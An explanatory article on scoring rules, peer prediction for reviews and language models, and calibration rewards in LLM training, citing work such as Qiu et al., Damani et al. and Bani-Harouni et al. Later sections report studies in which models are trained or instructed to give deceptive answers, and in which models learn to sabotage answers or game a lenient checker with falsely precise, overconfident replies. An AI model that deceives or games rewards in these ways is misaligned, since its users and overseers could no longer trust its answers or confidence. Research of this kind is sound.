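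Noise of this kind still makes it harder to tell which forecaster is better. When Hoga and Dimitriadis compared professional forecasts of US growth made one, two and four quarters ahead, the evidence that forecasts made later were better was stronger when they used a more precise measure of growth.

Flipped labels aren't right on average, since an event with a true chance of 0.8 shows up in the record 66 percent of the time. Even noise that is right on average distorts the scores when forecasters state a whole distribution. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) gives an example in which a quantity has a true variance of 2 but its recorded values have a variance of 3, so a perfect forecast looks too narrow when compared with the records.

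### Correcting the payment

The principal could make honesty optimal again by asking for the forecaster's belief, converting it to the probability of a recorded tornado, and scoring that probability. But the margin under the Brier rule would be multiplied by J², leaving 49 percent of its original size, and scores would still depend on the quality of the record.

Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, correct the payment instead. They start from any strictly proper rule S and pay

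R(q, 1) = [(1 − e₀)S(q, 1) − e₁S(q, 0)]/J if the record shows the event, and

R(q, 0) = [(1 − e₁)S(q, 0) − e₀S(q, 1)]/J if it doesn't.

To see why this works, suppose the event happened. The record shows it with probability 1 − e₁ and misses it with probability e₁, so the expected payment is (1 − e₁)R(q, 1) + e₁R(q, 0). The two terms in S(q, 0) cancel, leaving

[(1 − e₀)(1 − e₁) − e₀e₁]S(q, 1)/J.

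The bracket equals 1 − e₀ − e₁, which is J, so the expected payment is S(q, 1). The same steps give S(q, 0) if the event didn't happen. Every report therefore has the same expected payment as it would with a perfect record, which restores the full margin for honesty.

In the tangent picture from the theory of scoring rules, S(q, 0) and S(q, 1) are the heights of the tangent at q above the points 0 and 1. With these error rates, the corrected rule uses the heights of the same tangent at −0.143 and 1.286. These points average to 1 when there was a tornado (0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143) and to 0 when there wasn't.

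For an honest report of 0.8, the Brier rule gives these figures:

| | Perfect record | Noisy record, no correction | Noisy record, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment if the record shows a tornado | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.13 |
| Payment if it shows none | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Expected payment | 0.84 | 0.756 | 0.84 |
| Margin over a report of 0.66 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Variance of the payment | 0.058 | 0.081 | 0.165 |

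The corrected payment has nearly three times the variance it would have with a perfect record, so the principal needs nearly three times as many forecasts like this one to measure the average score with the same precision. The variance is proportional to 1/J². If both error rates were 0.45, making J = 0.1, she would need over 150 times as many forecasts as with a perfect record. The higher variance also gives a risk-averse forecaster more reason to hedge.

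The correction also widens the range of payments, from between 0 and 1 under the original Brier rule to between −0.29 and 1.29. A principal who can only pay between 0 and 1 would have to shrink the corrected payments to fit, which would cut the margin to 64 percent of its original size. No other rule could do much better, because moving a belief from 0 to 1 changes the chance of a recorded tornado by only J. With payments between 0 and 1, the average curvature therefore can't exceed 2J, which is 70 percent of the limit for a perfect record.

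Ferro had already proposed error-corrected scores on the same principle for weather forecasts, with tornadoes and aircraft icing among his examples. Liu, Wang and Chen drew on machine-learning work on noisy labels and developed their version mainly for cases where nobody learns the truth and other people's reports serve as the noisy record. A similar correction works for reinforcement learning with an unreliable grader.

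Bessac and Naveau suggest instead averaging the ordinary score over the possible truths given the record. This corrected score varies less than the ordinary score would against a perfect record, but it requires a prior probability for the event. If the principal's prior is 0.5 and a forecaster's evidence raises her own probability to 0.8, her best report under the error rates above is about 0.65, no better than without a correction. A forecaster who knows more than the principal therefore still gains by misreporting.

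### When the error rates are wrong

Surrogate scoring requires the exact error rates. If the principal uses estimates f₀ and f₁ instead of the true rates, the best report becomes

(e₀ + Jp − f₀)/(1 − f₀ − f₁).

In the running example, estimates of 0.05 and 0.10 correct too little, and the forecaster does best by reporting 0.72. Estimates of 0.15 and 0.25 correct too much, and the forecaster does best by exaggerating to 0.85.

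These mistakes matter much more when the record is poor. If both true rates are 0.45 and the principal puts e₁ at 0.47, a forecaster who believes 0.8 does best by claiming certainty. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018), an earlier version of the work, shows that an honest report comes close to the best available payment if the estimates are good enough. Its method pays nothing when the estimated rates add up to nearly 1, because the record then carries almost no information.

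One way to estimate the rates is to check part of the record against a better source. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* does this for pilots' reports of icing and for tornado sightings, using high-quality data or expert opinion.

A single pair of error rates may not be enough, even if accurate. Suppose half the forecasts concern towns, where the record is perfect, and half concern countryside, where e₀ = 0.2 and e₁ = 0.4. The average rates are still 0.1 and 0.2. If the principal corrects every payment with these averages, a forecaster who believes 0.8 in both places maximizes her expected payment by reporting 1 for the town and 0.6 for the countryside. Her reports still average 0.8, so their average wouldn't reveal the problem. Liu, Wang and Chen rule this out by assuming that, once the truth is fixed, the error is independent of anything the forecaster has observed.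 Here the principal could restore honesty by using separate rates for town and countryside.

Majority votes produce errors that depend on the item. If 70 percent of doctors would call a mole benign, a large panel will almost always vote "benign". A model scored against the vote does best by reporting nearly 100 percent, whereas randomly flipped labels would have favored a less confident report. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) raises this objection to fitting a model's confidence to voted labels, and instead fits the confidence to the spread of the annotators' answers.

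*LWCal* (2026) addresses the similar problem of adjusting a classifier's probabilities using labels that may be wrong. It gives less weight to labels that the classifier's own earlier scores contradict, and falls back on a more cautious method when contradictions are common. This may help clean up a dataset, but it would be a risky way to pay a forecaster, because if her own forecasts set the weights, a confident forecast would reduce the weight of any evidence against it.

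### Why huge penalties stop working

A principal might check a few reports and punish any lie severely, instead of correcting every payment. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) study this idea in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, using the example of a take-home exam. Each student reports her competence, meaning her expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1. She wants the highest possible grade, and the teacher can retest some students in class.

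If a retest reveals competence exactly, the teacher can retest 1 percent of students at random and give a grade of −200 to anyone whose result differs from her report. A lie raises a student's grade by at most 1 but carries an expected penalty of 2. Honest students are never penalized, so the teacher can make the penalty as large as she likes.

If the retest is instead a single pass-or-fail question, a student with a 70 percent chance of passing gets a higher expected grade by lying. An honest report of 0.7 can't match either possible result, 0 or 1, so she is always penalized and her expected grade is −1.31. If she claims to be perfect, she avoids the penalty whenever she passes, and her expected grade is 0.40.

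Tolerating some bad luck doesn't solve the problem. Suppose retest results follow a bell curve around the student's competence with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the teacher penalizes only students who fall more than 0.3 short of their report. Honest students are then almost never penalized. But if the penalty is still −200, a student in the middle of the scale does best by overstating her competence by about 0.10. If the teacher raises the penalty to −20,000, the same student does best by understating it by about 0.07. A penalty of about −2,250 would make honesty optimal, but the teacher can't find that figure without knowing the exact shape of the noise.

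Meir and colleagues instead design the grades so that each student's expected grade follows a proper scoring rule. In the simplest version, a student who reports r has a probability r of being retested. Without a retest her grade is r + ¼, and with one it is 2s − ¾, where s is her result. If her true competence is t, her expected grade is

(1 − r)(r + ¼) + r(2t − ¾) = ¼ + t² − (r − t)²,

which is the quadratic rule again. It works for any noise that leaves the retest right on average, but honest students can still be unlucky. One who reports 0.7 and fails a pass-or-fail retest gets −0.75. Meir and colleagues therefore require only that honest students get at least their true competence on average.

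The teacher can retest a tenth as many students by giving a grade of ¼ + 10r without a retest and 20s − 99.75 with one. An honest student with a competence of 0.7 then gets 7.25 without a retest, but −79.75 with one, even if she answers everything correctly. Her expected grade is still 0.74, and her margin for honesty is also unchanged. In this design, larger penalties let the teacher retest fewer students but don't make lying any less attractive.

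These grades are too high on average, by up to 0.25. Other versions reduce the excess by flattening the scoring rule, which also reduces the honesty margin. In one, no honest student's expected grade exceeds her competence by more than 0.02, but overstating 0.7 as 0.8 lowers a student's expected grade by only 0.0003 instead of 0.01. With even flatter rules and larger penalties, the teacher can retest almost nobody and still give honest students nearly the right grade on average, but the margin falls toward zero.

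## Reports scored against other reports, with a guaranteed margin

Sometimes there isn't even a noisy record of the truth to score reports against. A website that collects reviews of plumbers, for example, can't inspect the pipes and has only customers' reports. Under peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, the website pays each customer according to how well her report predicts another customer's.

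### Where the margin comes from

*Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback* (Jurca and Faltings, 2006) gives an example in which a good plumber does a satisfactory job 90 percent of the time and a bad plumber does so 20 percent of the time. Customers start out 80 percent sure that their plumber is good. After a satisfactory job, a customer becomes 95 percent sure and puts the chance that the next customer will be satisfied at 86 percent. After an unsatisfactory job, she becomes only 33 percent sure and puts that chance at 43 percent.

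The website asks each customer whether the job was good or bad. It turns her answer into a forecast of the probability that another customer will say "good", which is 0.86 if she said "good" and 0.43 if she said "bad". It then scores the forecast against the other customer's report with a strictly proper rule. If the other customer is honest, she expects the highest score when the website uses the forecast she believes, so she reports honestly. A lie swaps one forecast for the other, so the honesty margin under the Brier rule is (0.86 − 0.43)², or about 0.18. She can't lie by a smaller amount, because she has only two reports to choose from.

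The margin exists only because a customer's own experience changes what she expects others to say. If bad plumbers did satisfactory work 80 percent of the time, the two forecasts would be 0.88 and 0.87, and the margin would be about 0.0002. If bad plumbers did as well as good ones, the two customers' experiences would be independent and the margin would be zero.

The margin also shrinks as a plumber's reputation becomes settled. If customers are 99 percent sure that the plumber is good, one bad job barely changes their forecast, and the margin is about 0.003. Jurca and Faltings point out that a false review also changes a settled reputation less, so the temptation to lie falls too, but it may fall faster or slower than the margin.

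Paying customers for agreeing with each other doesn't always make them report honestly. If customers start out 90 percent sure that the plumber is good, even one whose job was done badly thinks the next customer has a 0.57 chance of being satisfied, so she does better to say "good". Peer prediction avoids this by paying more for agreement on the less expected report.

### Choosing the margin first

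A customer may gain by lying, for example by calling a good plumber bad to keep him available, or by praising a bad one to hurt his rivals. Jurca and Faltings therefore set the margin in advance, large enough to cover the most anyone could gain by lying, and look for the cheapest payments that provide it.

Suppose the job costs $100, a lie is worth up to $5 to the customer, and writing a review costs her $1 in effort. Write τ(g, b) for the payment to a customer who says "good" when her peer says "bad", and similarly for the other combinations. The website minimises its average payment to an honest customer,

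0.65τ(g, g) + 0.11τ(g, b) + 0.10τ(b, g) + 0.14τ(b, b),

subject to

0.86τ(g, g) + 0.14τ(g, b) − 0.86τ(b, g) − 0.14τ(b, b) ≥ 5,

0.43τ(b, g) + 0.57τ(b, b) − 0.43τ(g, g) − 0.57τ(g, b) ≥ 5,

0.86τ(g, g) + 0.14τ(g, b) ≥ 1,

0.43τ(b, g) + 0.57τ(b, b) ≥ 1,

with no payment below zero. The first two constraints require honesty to beat lying by $5 after a good job and after a bad one. The next two make an honest review worth writing. Everything is a weighted sum of the payments, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

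The cheapest solution pays nothing when the two customers disagree, because disagreement is more likely after a lie. The two margin constraints then determine the remaining payments, τ(g, g) = $8.26 and τ(b, b) = $15. After a good job, an honest customer expects $7.10 and a liar expects $2.10. After a bad job, an honest customer expects $8.55 and a liar expects $3.55. The website pays about $7.40 per review on average.

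In general, let P₁ be the probability that the peer says "good" after the customer's own job went well, and P₀ the probability after it went badly. For a required margin Λ, the payments are

τ(g, g) = Λ(2 − P₁ − P₀)/(P₁ − P₀), and τ(b, b) = Λ(P₁ + P₀)/(P₁ − P₀).

Doubling the margin doubles the cost. The cost also grows without limit as P₁ and P₀ approach each other. The table shows what a $5 margin costs if bad plumbers do better work.

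| Bad plumbers' success rate | P₁ and P₀ | Payments for agreeing on "good" and "bad" | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.86 and 0.43 | $8 and $15 | $7 |
| 50% | 0.85 and 0.68 | $14 and $44 | $12 |
| 80% | 0.88 and 0.87 | $83 and $577 | $74 |

Standard scoring rules can provide the same guarantee but cost two to three times as much. In one of Jurca and Faltings's examples, the margin must be $6 after a good job and $2 after a bad one. The linear program's payments average $7, against $19 for the quadratic rule, $17 for the spherical rule and $22 for the logarithmic rule. The quadratic rule pays at least $13 whenever the peer says "good", whatever the customer reports. Removing that $13 would leave the margin unchanged and cut the average cost to about $9. The rest of the difference is because the quadratic rule gives the same margin after either experience, so it gives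 $6 after a bad job, when only $2 is needed.

If the website doesn't know what a lie is worth to a reviewer, it can set a budget and use the program to find the largest margin that budget allows. In the plumber example, a budget of $7 per review gives a margin of $4.70. Comparing each review with several others also helps, because a group of reviews gives more information about the plumber than a single review does. In the example with the $6 and $2 margins, using three peers instead of one cuts the cost from $7 to $5.20.

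The website can also reduce the temptation to lie. Jurca and Faltings propose withholding some reviews that look false given other reviews, while still paying for them. A customer can't influence a reputation with a lie that the website never publishes. In the same example, a filter that drops at most 2 percent of useful reviews lowers the cost to about $2.

### When the website misjudges what customers believe

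These guarantees depend on the website knowing the customers' beliefs. Jurca and Faltings's *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments* shows that even a small error can break them. Suppose a customer starts out 82 percent sure that the plumber is good, instead of 80 percent, and gets a bad job. She now expects her peer to say "good" with probability 0.45, not 0.43. Honesty pays her $8.25 on average, while lying pays $3.72 plus the $5 she gains from the lie, which is about 50 cents more.

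Asking customers for their initial beliefs doesn't solve the problem if they answer after the job. This customer could claim that the job went well and that she had been only 11 percent sure the plumber was good. The website would then infer a final belief of about 36 percent, almost the same as if she had told the truth on both points. Jurca and Faltings calculate that the two lies earn her $17.56, including the $5 gain, compared with $8.79 for honesty. Customers who state their beliefs before the job can't do this, but collecting those statements takes time and effort.

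Instead, Jurca and Faltings require the margin to hold for every belief within a range. In the plumber example, suppose a customer's forecast of her peer's report may differ from the website's by up to x. If the website multiplies the original payments by k, the smallest possible margin is about k(5 − 23.26x) dollars. Keeping that margin at $5 raises the average cost from $7.40 to about $10 when x is 0.05, about $14 when x is 0.10, and over $100 when x is 0.20. Beyond about 0.215, no payments can guarantee a margin, because the same forecast could come from a customer with a good job or one with a bad job.

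Allowing initial beliefs to differ by up to 10 percentage points raised Jurca and Faltings's costs about tenfold, on average, across 2,000 randomly generated cases. Some of the increase occurs because their method imposes stricter constraints than necessary.

*A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction* (Frongillo and Witkowski, 2017) represents beliefs as points on a map. With two reports, the map is a line from 0 to 1. Under the original payments, "good" pays more when a customer's forecast is above 0.645, halfway between 0.43 and 0.86, so her forecast can be off by up to 0.215 before the payments alone favor a lie.

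With three possible reports, a belief about the peer's report is a point in a triangle, and the payments divide the triangle into three regions, one for each report. Frongillo and Witkowski prove that these regions always form a power diagram, in which each region has a "site" and a weight, and a point belongs to the region for which its squared distance to the site, minus the weight, is smallest. Conversely, every power diagram corresponds to some set of payments. Together, these results show whether honest reporting is possible for a given set of beliefs. The boundaries between regions must be straight, so no payments work if separating the beliefs requires a curved boundary.

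They also show how to compute the payments that tolerate the largest errors about beliefs, under a definition of robustness that includes Jurca and Faltings's as a special case. If we measure error by ordinary distance on the map, the quadratic rule is one of the best choices. It makes a customer choose the report whose associated belief is closest to her own, so every boundary lies midway between two of those beliefs. No mechanism can tolerate an error of more than half the distance between the closest two, because the ranges of possible beliefs around them would overlap. This limit assumes that customers have no outside reason to lie. The margin is zero at the boundary, so a website that must also outweigh a $5 gain from lying can tolerate only smaller errors.

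### When everyone says the same thing

The main objection to peer prediction is that it makes honesty worthwhile only if other people are honest. With the payments of $8.26 and $15, customers could agree to call every plumber bad. Each would then collect $15 every time, about twice the average when everyone reports honestly. A customer who honestly reported a good job would get nothing, so her honesty margin would be −$15. Agreeing to call every plumber good would also pay slightly more than honesty.

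Experiments have had mixed results. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) describes a study by Gao and colleagues in which online workers told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. The task took little effort, and the experimenters hadn't told the workers that honesty was an equilibrium. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson, 2013) reports that reviewers in a peer-review experiment were more accurate when their rewards depended on comparisons with other reviews.

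One way to discourage collusion is to stop paying customers when all the reports agree. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, compare each report with at least three others and reward a customer when all but one of them agree with her. In the plumber example, their formula pays about $33 for saying "good" when exactly two of three peers say "good", and $60 for saying "bad" when exactly two say "bad". If everyone gives the same answer, nobody earns anything, and a tiny reward for contradicting a unanimous group gives each customer a reason to answer differently. These payments average $9.70 per review and keep the $5 margin, while the cheapest three-peer payments without protection against collusion average $5.90.

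This protection covers customers who all follow the same simple rule, such as "always say bad" or "always say the opposite". If they can assign different rules to different people, some dishonest equilibrium always exists, though the website can make it pay less than honesty. If customers can compare experiences before reporting, no payments can make honesty strictly better for everyone. A few honest customers outside the colluding group help a great deal. With four reports and a suitable version of these payments, honesty is the only equilibrium even if three of the four customers collude, as long as they don't share the money.

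Kong and colleagues instead leave the dishonest equilibria in place but make honesty pay more than any of them. They do this for the case of two possible reports, partly by choosing the scoring rule carefully. They also find the rule that gives honesty the largest advantage over other informative equilibria. Their analysis covers customers who randomize their reports, which Jurca and Faltings's doesn't, but it requires one report to be more common than the other. Otherwise, a group in which everyone swaps "good" and "bad" would look just like an honest one.

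When people answer many similar questions, a website can also reward two people if their answers to the same question match and penalize them if their answers to different questions match. Frongillo and Witkowski describe a mechanism of this kind by Dasgupta and Ghosh. In the plumber example, two honest customers agree about 79 percent of the time if they hired the same plumber and 64 percent of the time if they hired different ones. If each match counts for 1, honesty therefore earns 0.16 on average, whereas always saying "bad" earns nothing because the reward and the penalty cancel.

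### Language models scored by their peers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models when no trustworthy judge is available. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without seeing a second participant's answer and then after seeing it. The second participant's score is

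log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer),

where the source is the participant being scored and the target is the one whose answer the expert predicts. The expert also sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so that it can learn how the two are related. The participants take turns in each role.

An answer that doesn't help the expert scores zero on average. If the expert and participants share correct beliefs about how answers are related, an honest answer's average score is the mutual information between the two answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Altering an answer can't add information, so honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher average score. This deals with the payoff problem in the plumber example, because giving the same answer to everything now scores zero.

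However, the theorem guarantees only that the honesty margin isn't negative. Jurca and Faltings's program sets a minimum margin, but it needs a constraint for every possible lie, which is easy with two possible reports and infeasible with answers of several hundred words. A second theorem allows beliefs to differ and shows that, with enough varied participants and experts, nobody can gain more than ε by lying. If the two constants that describe how much beliefs vary add up to 1, keeping the gain below 0.1 takes at least about 400 participants and as many experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so its evidence has to come from its results rather than from the theorem.

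Qiu and colleagues drew 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. They lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To restore the accuracy, they trained the model on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high and one low peer-prediction score. They used direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than asking a language model to grade the answers directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

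The correct answers served only to measure the result, not to compute the scores. The scores reward information about what other models will say. If all the participants share a misconception, a model can earn a good score by honestly stating it, even though it is false.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether scores could distinguish honest versions of a model from versions of the same model instructed to give false but convincing answers. Direct judging became worse than guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked with participants more than 100 times the expert's size. The same trend appeared with a model that ordinary training on human feedback had taught to mislead people.

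Their explanation is that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies heavily on the source. An honest source then helps it a lot and a deceptive one misleads it badly, which widens the gap between the two sources' scores. A strong expert can predict much of the target's answer without help.

The detailed results don't consistently follow that trend, so the size gap alone doesn't determine how well the method works. An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest version higher on 79 percent of questions when the participants were Qwen2.5-7B models, and on 54 percent when they were copies of itself. But a Qwen2.5-3B expert did so on only 44 percent with the 7B participants, which is worse than chance, while a 7B expert did so on 81 percent with much smaller 1.5B participants.

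A stronger expert can even make the scores misleading. In a test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness:

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

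With a 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain a negative correlation. Qiu and colleagues also found that the correlation between average score and average accuracy varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They recommend that developers check a proposed expert on questions with known answers, but the results may not hold for another subject.

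Deceptive majorities also remain a problem. With four Llama participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored worse than honest ones when only one participant was deceptive, but better when two or three were. A 360-million-parameter expert was more resistant to deceptive majorities. Qiu and colleagues also compared each participant's score with what it would have earned by switching between honesty and deception while the others' answers stayed fixed, which directly measures the honesty margin. With the small expert, that margin was positive overall even when three of the four participants were deceptive. But the training pairs came from raw scores, which compare one participant's answer with another's, and those gave mixed results in that case.

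## Language models trained to state calibrated confidence

When a training question has an answer key, a developer can score the model's stated probability that its answer is right, much as a meteorologist scores a rain forecast. But the model also chooses the answer, so it could score well by giving one that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. A good reward therefore needs two positive margins, one for stating confidence honestly and one for giving the best answer available.

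### A reward for the answer and the confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, looks for weaknesses in it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of q. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², or 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q².

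If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The margin for honest confidence is the usual Brier one. The margin for choosing an answer with chance p₁ over one with a lower chance p₂ is

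p₁² − p₂² = (p₁ − p₂)(p₁ + p₂).

RLCR's margin for the better answer is smallest when the model's answers are least likely to be correct. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being correct gets 0.11 more expected reward than one with a 50 percent chance, but an answer with a 10 percent chance gets only 0.0075 more than one with a 5 percent chance. A reward for correctness alone would give margins of 0.10 and 0.05.

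*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives RLCR's reward from users' attitudes to risk, which helps explain the thin margin. Suppose each user acts on an answer only if the stated confidence exceeds a personal threshold t. A user who acts gains 2(1 − t) if the answer is right and loses 2t if it is wrong. Averaging over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives RLCR's reward. Only users with thresholds below 0.1 would act on an answer stated with 10 percent confidence, so raising the chance of a right answer from 5 to 10 percent helps few users.

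A developer can widen the margin by increasing the bonus for correct answers. If the bonus is λ instead of 1, the margin becomes (p₁ − p₂)(λ − 1 + p₁ + p₂). Doubling the bonus from 1 to 2 raises the margin between answers with 10 and 5 percent chances of being correct from 0.0075 to 0.0575, without changing the best confidence to state for either answer.

### Why the penalty must be bounded

Without a bonus for correctness, the expected reward for honest confidence is −p(1 − p), which is as high for an answer certain to be wrong as for one certain to be right. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model they had already trained for accuracy. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

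They prove that a proper rule avoids this problem if, at every stated confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR's reward meets this condition because, at stated confidence q, a right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². The two rewards are equal at q = 0, so the bonus of 1 for a right answer is only just large enough.

The logarithmic rule fails this test because its penalties have no limit. With a bonus of 1, a right answer at a confidence of 0.01 earns 1 + ln 0.01, or about −3.6, while a wrong one earns about −0.01. The expected reward for an honest attempt is

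p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is negative for every chance between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0. The model therefore does better by sabotaging any question on which its chance is below 65 percent. A larger bonus lowers that figure, but no finite bonus brings it to zero.

Damani and colleagues tested this by having a model predict the next draw from a random process with five possible outcomes, after seeing up to five earlier draws. The prompt also allowed the model to answer −1 with zero confidence if it was unsure. Under the logarithmic rule, the model learned to answer −1 almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. Under the Brier rule, it kept guessing and was right 34 percent of the time.

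The same logarithmic reward didn't cause a collapse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was 59.5 percent, compared with 62.1 percent under the Brier rule. Many of the training questions lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them, so the model's chance of answering correctly must often have been below 65 percent, where the margin is negative. Sabotage then earns more reward than honesty, but the model has to try it during training to learn it, and the prompt in the guessing game had mentioned it.

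### What the training runs found

For the main HotpotQA experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions. They removed none, one or both of the key paragraphs from each question to vary the model's uncertainty. They also trained a version on 15,000 mathematics problems. They used GRPO without dividing by the spread of rewards and without a KL penalty, so neither altered the margins.

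*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic rule but removes the incentive to sabotage answers. The model answers the question first, and training rewards only the confidence it then states in that fixed answer. The confidence is clipped to between 0.001 and 0.999 to keep the penalties finite. In a combined reward, clipping alone would protect the answers only if the bonus for correctness were at least 6.9. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and a 10 earns more reward than a 9 only if the chance of being right is above about 98 percent, compared with 95 percent under the Brier rule.

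Both groups sort answers into bands by stated confidence and report the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. Each cell below gives accuracy, then calibration error.

| Model and test | Before training | Trained for correctness only | Trained with a confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
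| The same model, six other datasets | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B, trivia questions | 63.1%, 0.35 | not tested | 63.1%, 0.02 |

Confidence rewards greatly improved calibration on the kind of question used in training, but improved it less on other kinds. The trivia-trained Llama model's calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions but stayed at about 0.29 on commonsense questions. Results also varied by model. After training with RLCR, Qwen3-8B had an error of 0.23 on HotpotQA, and after training with Rewarding Doubt, Qwen2.5-7B had an error of 0.13 on trivia.

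A model can also have a low calibration error by luck. The Qwen model trained only for correctness stated 85 to 100 percent confidence in nearly everything, so on a commonsense test where about 90 percent of its answers were right, its calibration error was only 0.09, compared with 0.30 for RLCR. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore also measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. After training, the Llama model gave a random right answer higher confidence than a random wrong one about 86 percent of the time, up from 59 percent.

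Later work disputes the claim that RLCR does not reduce accuracy. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B three times with RLCR and three times for correctness alone. RLCR averaged 68.2 percent in mathematics and 55.3 percent in coding, compared with 70.6 and 58.1 percent for correctness alone. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) also found a loss and offered an explanation. If a model is overconfident and its right answers tend to be its more confident ones, training that lowers its confidence also makes those right answers less likely. RLCR's theorem describes the best possible behavior, not how training gets there. The thin margin on hard questions may also contribute to the loss.

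Ma and colleagues reward the answer and the confidence separately, so that each reward affects only its own part of the text. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, this method reached 72.2 percent accuracy in mathematics, but its calibration error was 0.22, higher than RLCR's 0.16.

Fan and colleagues also found that models trained to write out their confidence use only a handful of values, and often give right and wrong answers the same one. They attribute this to randomly sampling the number as text, so they instead read the confidence from the model's relative probabilities for two reserved symbols. The reward also does little to encourage finer distinctions, since rounding to the nearest tenth lowers the average reward by at most 0.0025.

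### When the checker is wrong

These results depend on the check that decides whether an answer is right. For one HotpotQA question about an actor's nationality, the answer key has "Lithuanian-born French". An RLCR-trained model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4. Damani and colleagues required an exact match on this dataset, so the answer counted as wrong. Bani-Harouni and colleagues accepted trivia answers that shared enough words with the key. By their formula, "French" would score 0.67, counting the hyphenated word as one, which is above the pass mark of 0.5. Each experiment used its own check for both the training reward and the main test score, so the calibration error wouldn't reveal a consistent mistake in the check.

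Damani and colleagues found that mistakes in checking math answers could make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. The next two examples are calculations of how a less reliable checker would affect RLCR's reward, not experimental results.

Suppose a checker accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of right ones at random, so that J = 0.7. If an answer has chance p of being right, the checker accepts it with probability 0.1 + 0.7p, which replaces p in the reward. Answers with chances of 0.6 and 0.5 then pass with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.45. The better answer still gets the higher reward, but its margin falls from 0.11 to 0.07. The ranking stays the same whenever J is above 0, because better answers still pass more often. The margin between answers with chances of 0.10 and 0.05 grows slightly,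 from 0.0075 to 0.011, because false acceptances move both probabilities away from zero, where the reward is flattest.

The stated confidence does change, because the model does best by stating the probability that its answer will be accepted, as with forecasts scored against a noisy record. If an answer has a 90 percent chance of being right, that probability is 0.73, and stating it earns 0.029 more than stating 0.9. The same random errors therefore leave a positive margin for the best answer but a negative one for honest confidence.

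Suppose the checker is a language model that accepts wrong answers more often when they look precise. It accepts 80 percent of right answers, whether vague or precise, but 10 percent of vague wrong answers and 50 percent of precise wrong ones. A model asked when a bridge opened could answer "in the 1840s", with a 60 percent chance of being right, or give an exact date, with a 30 percent chance.

- The vague answer passes with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52, so its expected reward is 0.52², or 0.27.
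- The exact date passes with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59, so its expected reward is 0.59², or 0.35.

The answer that is half as likely to be right scores 0.08 higher, and the best confidence to state with it is 0.59, nearly twice its true chance of being right. The ranking reverses once the checker accepts more than 40 percent of wrong dates. If the checker instead favored something the model could add to any answer, such as a confident tone, the model would do best by adding it to its best answer. The ranking of answers would not change, but the stated confidence would be too high.

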